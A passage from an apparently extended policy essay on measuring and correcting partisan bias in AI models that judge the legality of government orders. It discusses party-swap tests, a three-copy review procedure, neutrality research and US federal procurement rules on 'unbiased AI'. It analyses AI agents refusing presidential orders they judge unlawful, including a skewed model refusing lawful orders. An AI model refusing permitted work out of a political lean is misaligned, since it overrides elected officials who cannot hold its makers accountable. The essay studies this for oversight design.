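Review by one lawyer from each party is the only one of these remedies that addresses all three effects, because a lawyer from the disfavoured side has reason to notice a slanted theory as well as a slanted verdict. Kahan and colleagues' results for judges suggest that such pairs might often agree. People's errors also overlap less than models' do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

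This arrangement is difficult to apply when the two lawyers disagree. If the system may refuse only when both call an order unlawful, disputed orders go ahead, which favours whoever is president. If it may act only when both call the order lawful, the opposition's lawyer can block any order. Either rule treats the two parties alike over several presidencies, but the first is easier to defend for most orders because the second would give the losing party a veto over the elected government. Disputes over orders that could do irreversible harm might instead go to a court.

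Lawyers are also slow and expensive, so they can review only a small share of what an AI agent does.

### A procedure that combines them

The remedies are more useful together, since a cheap automatic check can select the few orders that need a lawyer:

1. Separate software removes the president's name and party, the date and other identifying details from the order. It attaches the statute and the precedents that a fixed search rule has found.
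2. A fresh copy of the model, without web search, judges the redacted order.
3. Two more fresh copies judge the same text, one with a Republican label and one with a Democratic label.
4. If all three verdicts agree, that verdict stands. If any of them differs, the order goes to a person, along with the three sets of reasons.
5. The system records every verdict, so that an auditor can later look for patterns.

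This takes three judgments instead of one, which is little extra work for a language model. In the earlier examples, contested orders made up 2 per cent of an agent's work, and the party label changed the verdict on 15 per cent of them. The procedure would therefore refer about 3 orders in every 1,000 because of the label, plus some whose verdicts changed at random.

Step 2 is needed because two labelled copies can agree even when mentioning a party has affected both. Step 4 sends disagreements to a person because the comparison can't show which verdict was right.

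Like any party swap, the procedure detects only actor effects. To find policy and doctrine effects, a government would also have to send lawyers from both parties a random sample of the orders for which all three verdicts were the same.

### Why equal totals are the wrong target

A simpler remedy would be to adjust the system until it finds the same share of each party's orders unlawful, but this would introduce a bias if a larger share of one party's orders is in fact unlawful.

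In the earlier base-rate example, an impartial judge flagged 62 orders from one administration and 41 from a second, which had issued half as many unlawful orders. To equalise the totals at 62, the judge would have to flag 21 more of the second administration's orders. Only 6 of that administration's unlawful orders had gone unflagged, so at least 15 of the new flags would be on lawful orders. To equalise at 41, the judge would have to drop 21 of the 62 flags against the first administration. Only 14 of the 62 were mistakes, so at least 7 more unlawful orders would go unflagged.

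Those are the best possible results, since they assume the judge knows which flags to change. The rule would also reward misconduct, because if the number of refusals is fixed, each additional unlawful order lowers the chance that the system will refuse any particular one.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, makes a similar point about persuasion. In one experiment, conversations with language models moved people of all political orientations slightly towards voting for Joe Biden. Stray argues that this doesn't by itself show bias, because people ought to change their minds when they hear better arguments. Whether the models were biased depends on why people moved. Similarly, unequal totals justify investigating a model, but are not by themselves a good reason to correct it.

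### Whether a model can be neutral at all

Every remedy requires someone to decide what an unskewed model would do. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral. They say a model can't avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and intentions are hidden. People also introduce bias when they choose and rate training data.

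"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Some of them suit a chatbot much better than an agent that has to either carry out an order or refuse it.

| Technique | What the system does | Applied to legality judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Leaves the official who gave the order unchecked |
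| Avoidance | Offers related facts without answering | Has the same problem |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Helps a reviewing lawyer, but can't settle whether to act |
| Output transparency | Labels the slant of an answer | Could name the legal theory behind a verdict |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers alike when only background details change | Is what a party swap tests |
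| Reflective neutrality | Matches its bias to the user's | Gives each administration a friendly judge |
| System transparency | Discloses the system's overall bias | Could include published party-swap results |
| Neutrality through diversity | Exists alongside systems with other biases | Supports using several suppliers |

*The last column applies the paper's techniques to the review of government orders.*

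The impossibility argument is stronger for questions of value than for questions of law. People who disagree about border fences can still agree that a statute means the same thing under either party's president, and correcting an actor effect requires only that agreement. The argument applies almost fully to a doctrine effect. A narrow reading of emergency powers, a broad one and a compromise between them all have political consequences, and the compromise is not neutral merely because it lies in the middle.

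Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a measurable definition of neutrality, which he calls maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer on a controversial topic to people on each side and ask whether it fairly includes their view among others. The most neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that is equal on both sides. If one answer wins approval from 80 per cent of the left and 30 per cent of the right, a second from 55 per cent of each, and a third from 20 per cent of each, the second is the most neutral. The definition draws on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in terms that the main participants would accept as fair.

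Stray's approval standard suits explanations better than verdicts. A decision can't call an action both lawful and unlawful, and a president's supporters may feel that any adverse ruling leaves out their view. But a memo that sets out the arguments for a reviewing lawyer, or the reasons attached to a refusal, could meet the standard. Stray accepts that approval may be low on the most divisive questions, perhaps only 20 per cent from each side, and that someone has to decide which groups count as sides. For legal questions, the groups could be lawyers who have served each party's administrations, since most voters haven't read the statute.

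### The federal government's own standard

The federal government has set its own standard for the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

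The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into buying rules in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. New contracts must require compliance with its principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, sellers have to supply their usage policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the instructions built into the model and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired political prompts. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

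Agencies spent 2026 writing these rules into their contracts, with some variation:

- In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for Pentagon purchases, in a memo quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*. He also wanted models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.
- In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on enforcing the two principles in its own purchases.
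- In the autumn, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that became mandatory on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it dropped a ban on partisan judgments that had appeared in earlier drafts and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time.
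- On 20 October, a Pentagon memo reminded its buyers that the White House directives are mandatory and gave them template contract language, as reported by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

#### The case for the rules

A government that pays for a model can reasonably decide what it wants from the model, and citizens of both parties have an interest in agencies using politically neutral software. The "Woke AI" executive order doesn't regulate the private market. It also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and test results, so the government needn't approve every answer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the order likely constitutional and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly worded, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*.

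The worry about skewed legality judgments strengthens this case. If a company's staff have given a model a political lean, and the model then refuses an elected president's lawful orders, voters have no way to remove the people responsible. Existing rules could already help, because an agency that may ask a seller for tests with paired political prompts could ask for a test of whether the model's legality judgments change when the parties are swapped. The two principles don't limit that test to a lean in one direction.

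#### The objection that the president would judge his own orders

The administration that decides what counts as ideological also issues the orders that the model would review. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objects that the executive order on AI never defines "ideological bias", and that vague rules invite arbitrary power. It cites Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. He took the ranking as evidence that the models disregarded objective facts. R Street's *Trump’s woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* argues that undefined terms also let future administrations interpret the order as they see fit.

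An official could use the same reasoning on a legality judgment. If a model advised that one of the president's orders was unlawful, the official could class that advice as ideological content and suspend the model, and the company would have a strong reason to make the next version more agreeable. The public might never learn of it. In an early draft of its clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy helps prevent companies from training their models to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

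The same draft said that a model must not refuse work because of the company's "discretionary policies". A company could argue that refusing unlawful orders isn't a discretionary policy, and that the contract covered only lawful government purposes. But the government would presumably have decided first whether its purpose was lawful, which is what a law-following AI is supposed to check.

The executive order allows partisan judgments that the user has asked for. An agency that writes the model's instructions is in effect the user. It could tell the model to adopt the administration's reading of every statute, and the model would arguably still count as neutral under the order.

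Critics also say that the administration has applied its standard selectively. In the Nextgov commentary *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, Valerie Wirtschafter describes how Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful purposes" in its Pentagon contract or be designated a supply-chain risk. She says he presented the dispute as a fight against woke AI. In her tests the previous year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been among the models closest to neutral, mostly because it refused to give political opinions. She writes that the Pentagon made no comparable effort to move Grok towards neutrality, although Grok's answers had shifted towards Elon Musk's views. Her evidence comes from political quizzes, which she calls an imperfect measure. The dispute was also about limits on military use, so it is weaker evidence of how the neutrality rules work in practice than of how easily an official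 can apply the word "woke" to a different disagreement.

There appears to be no public case of an agency using these rules to change how a model judges the president's orders. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the final version of the GSA's clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to pressure a supplier (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

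### Independent and bipartisan auditors

If neither the company nor the president should have the final word, someone else has to do the testing. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises M-26-04 because it lets sellers evaluate themselves and asks agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. The memo also allows complaints about biased answers to go only to the seller. Hickok wants independent evaluation before purchase, a public register of agencies' systems and a public channel for complaints. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined a coalition that urged the budget office to act on Grok, so she is a participant in the dispute, but her proposals would apply to every supplier.

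Forum AI suggests that the government set ground rules and leave the judging of particular answers to a bipartisan group of experts. That division would suit legality judgments well. Congress could require a party swap and set the largest acceptable gap. Auditors appointed by the leaders of both parties could write the test orders, keep them secret until after the test, and then publish them with the results for every model. Their terms could run past the next presidential election, so that nobody choosing the method would know whose orders it would be used on.

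Bipartisan auditors would also have blind spots. Both parties tend to value presidential power when they hold the White House, so their appointees might tolerate a model that defers too much to every president. The auditors could also agree that a model treats the two parties alike but disagree about whether its theory of emergency powers is correct. They could then publish which theory the model applies and how often the choice of theory changes its verdicts, and leave Congress or the courts to decide whether that theory is acceptable.
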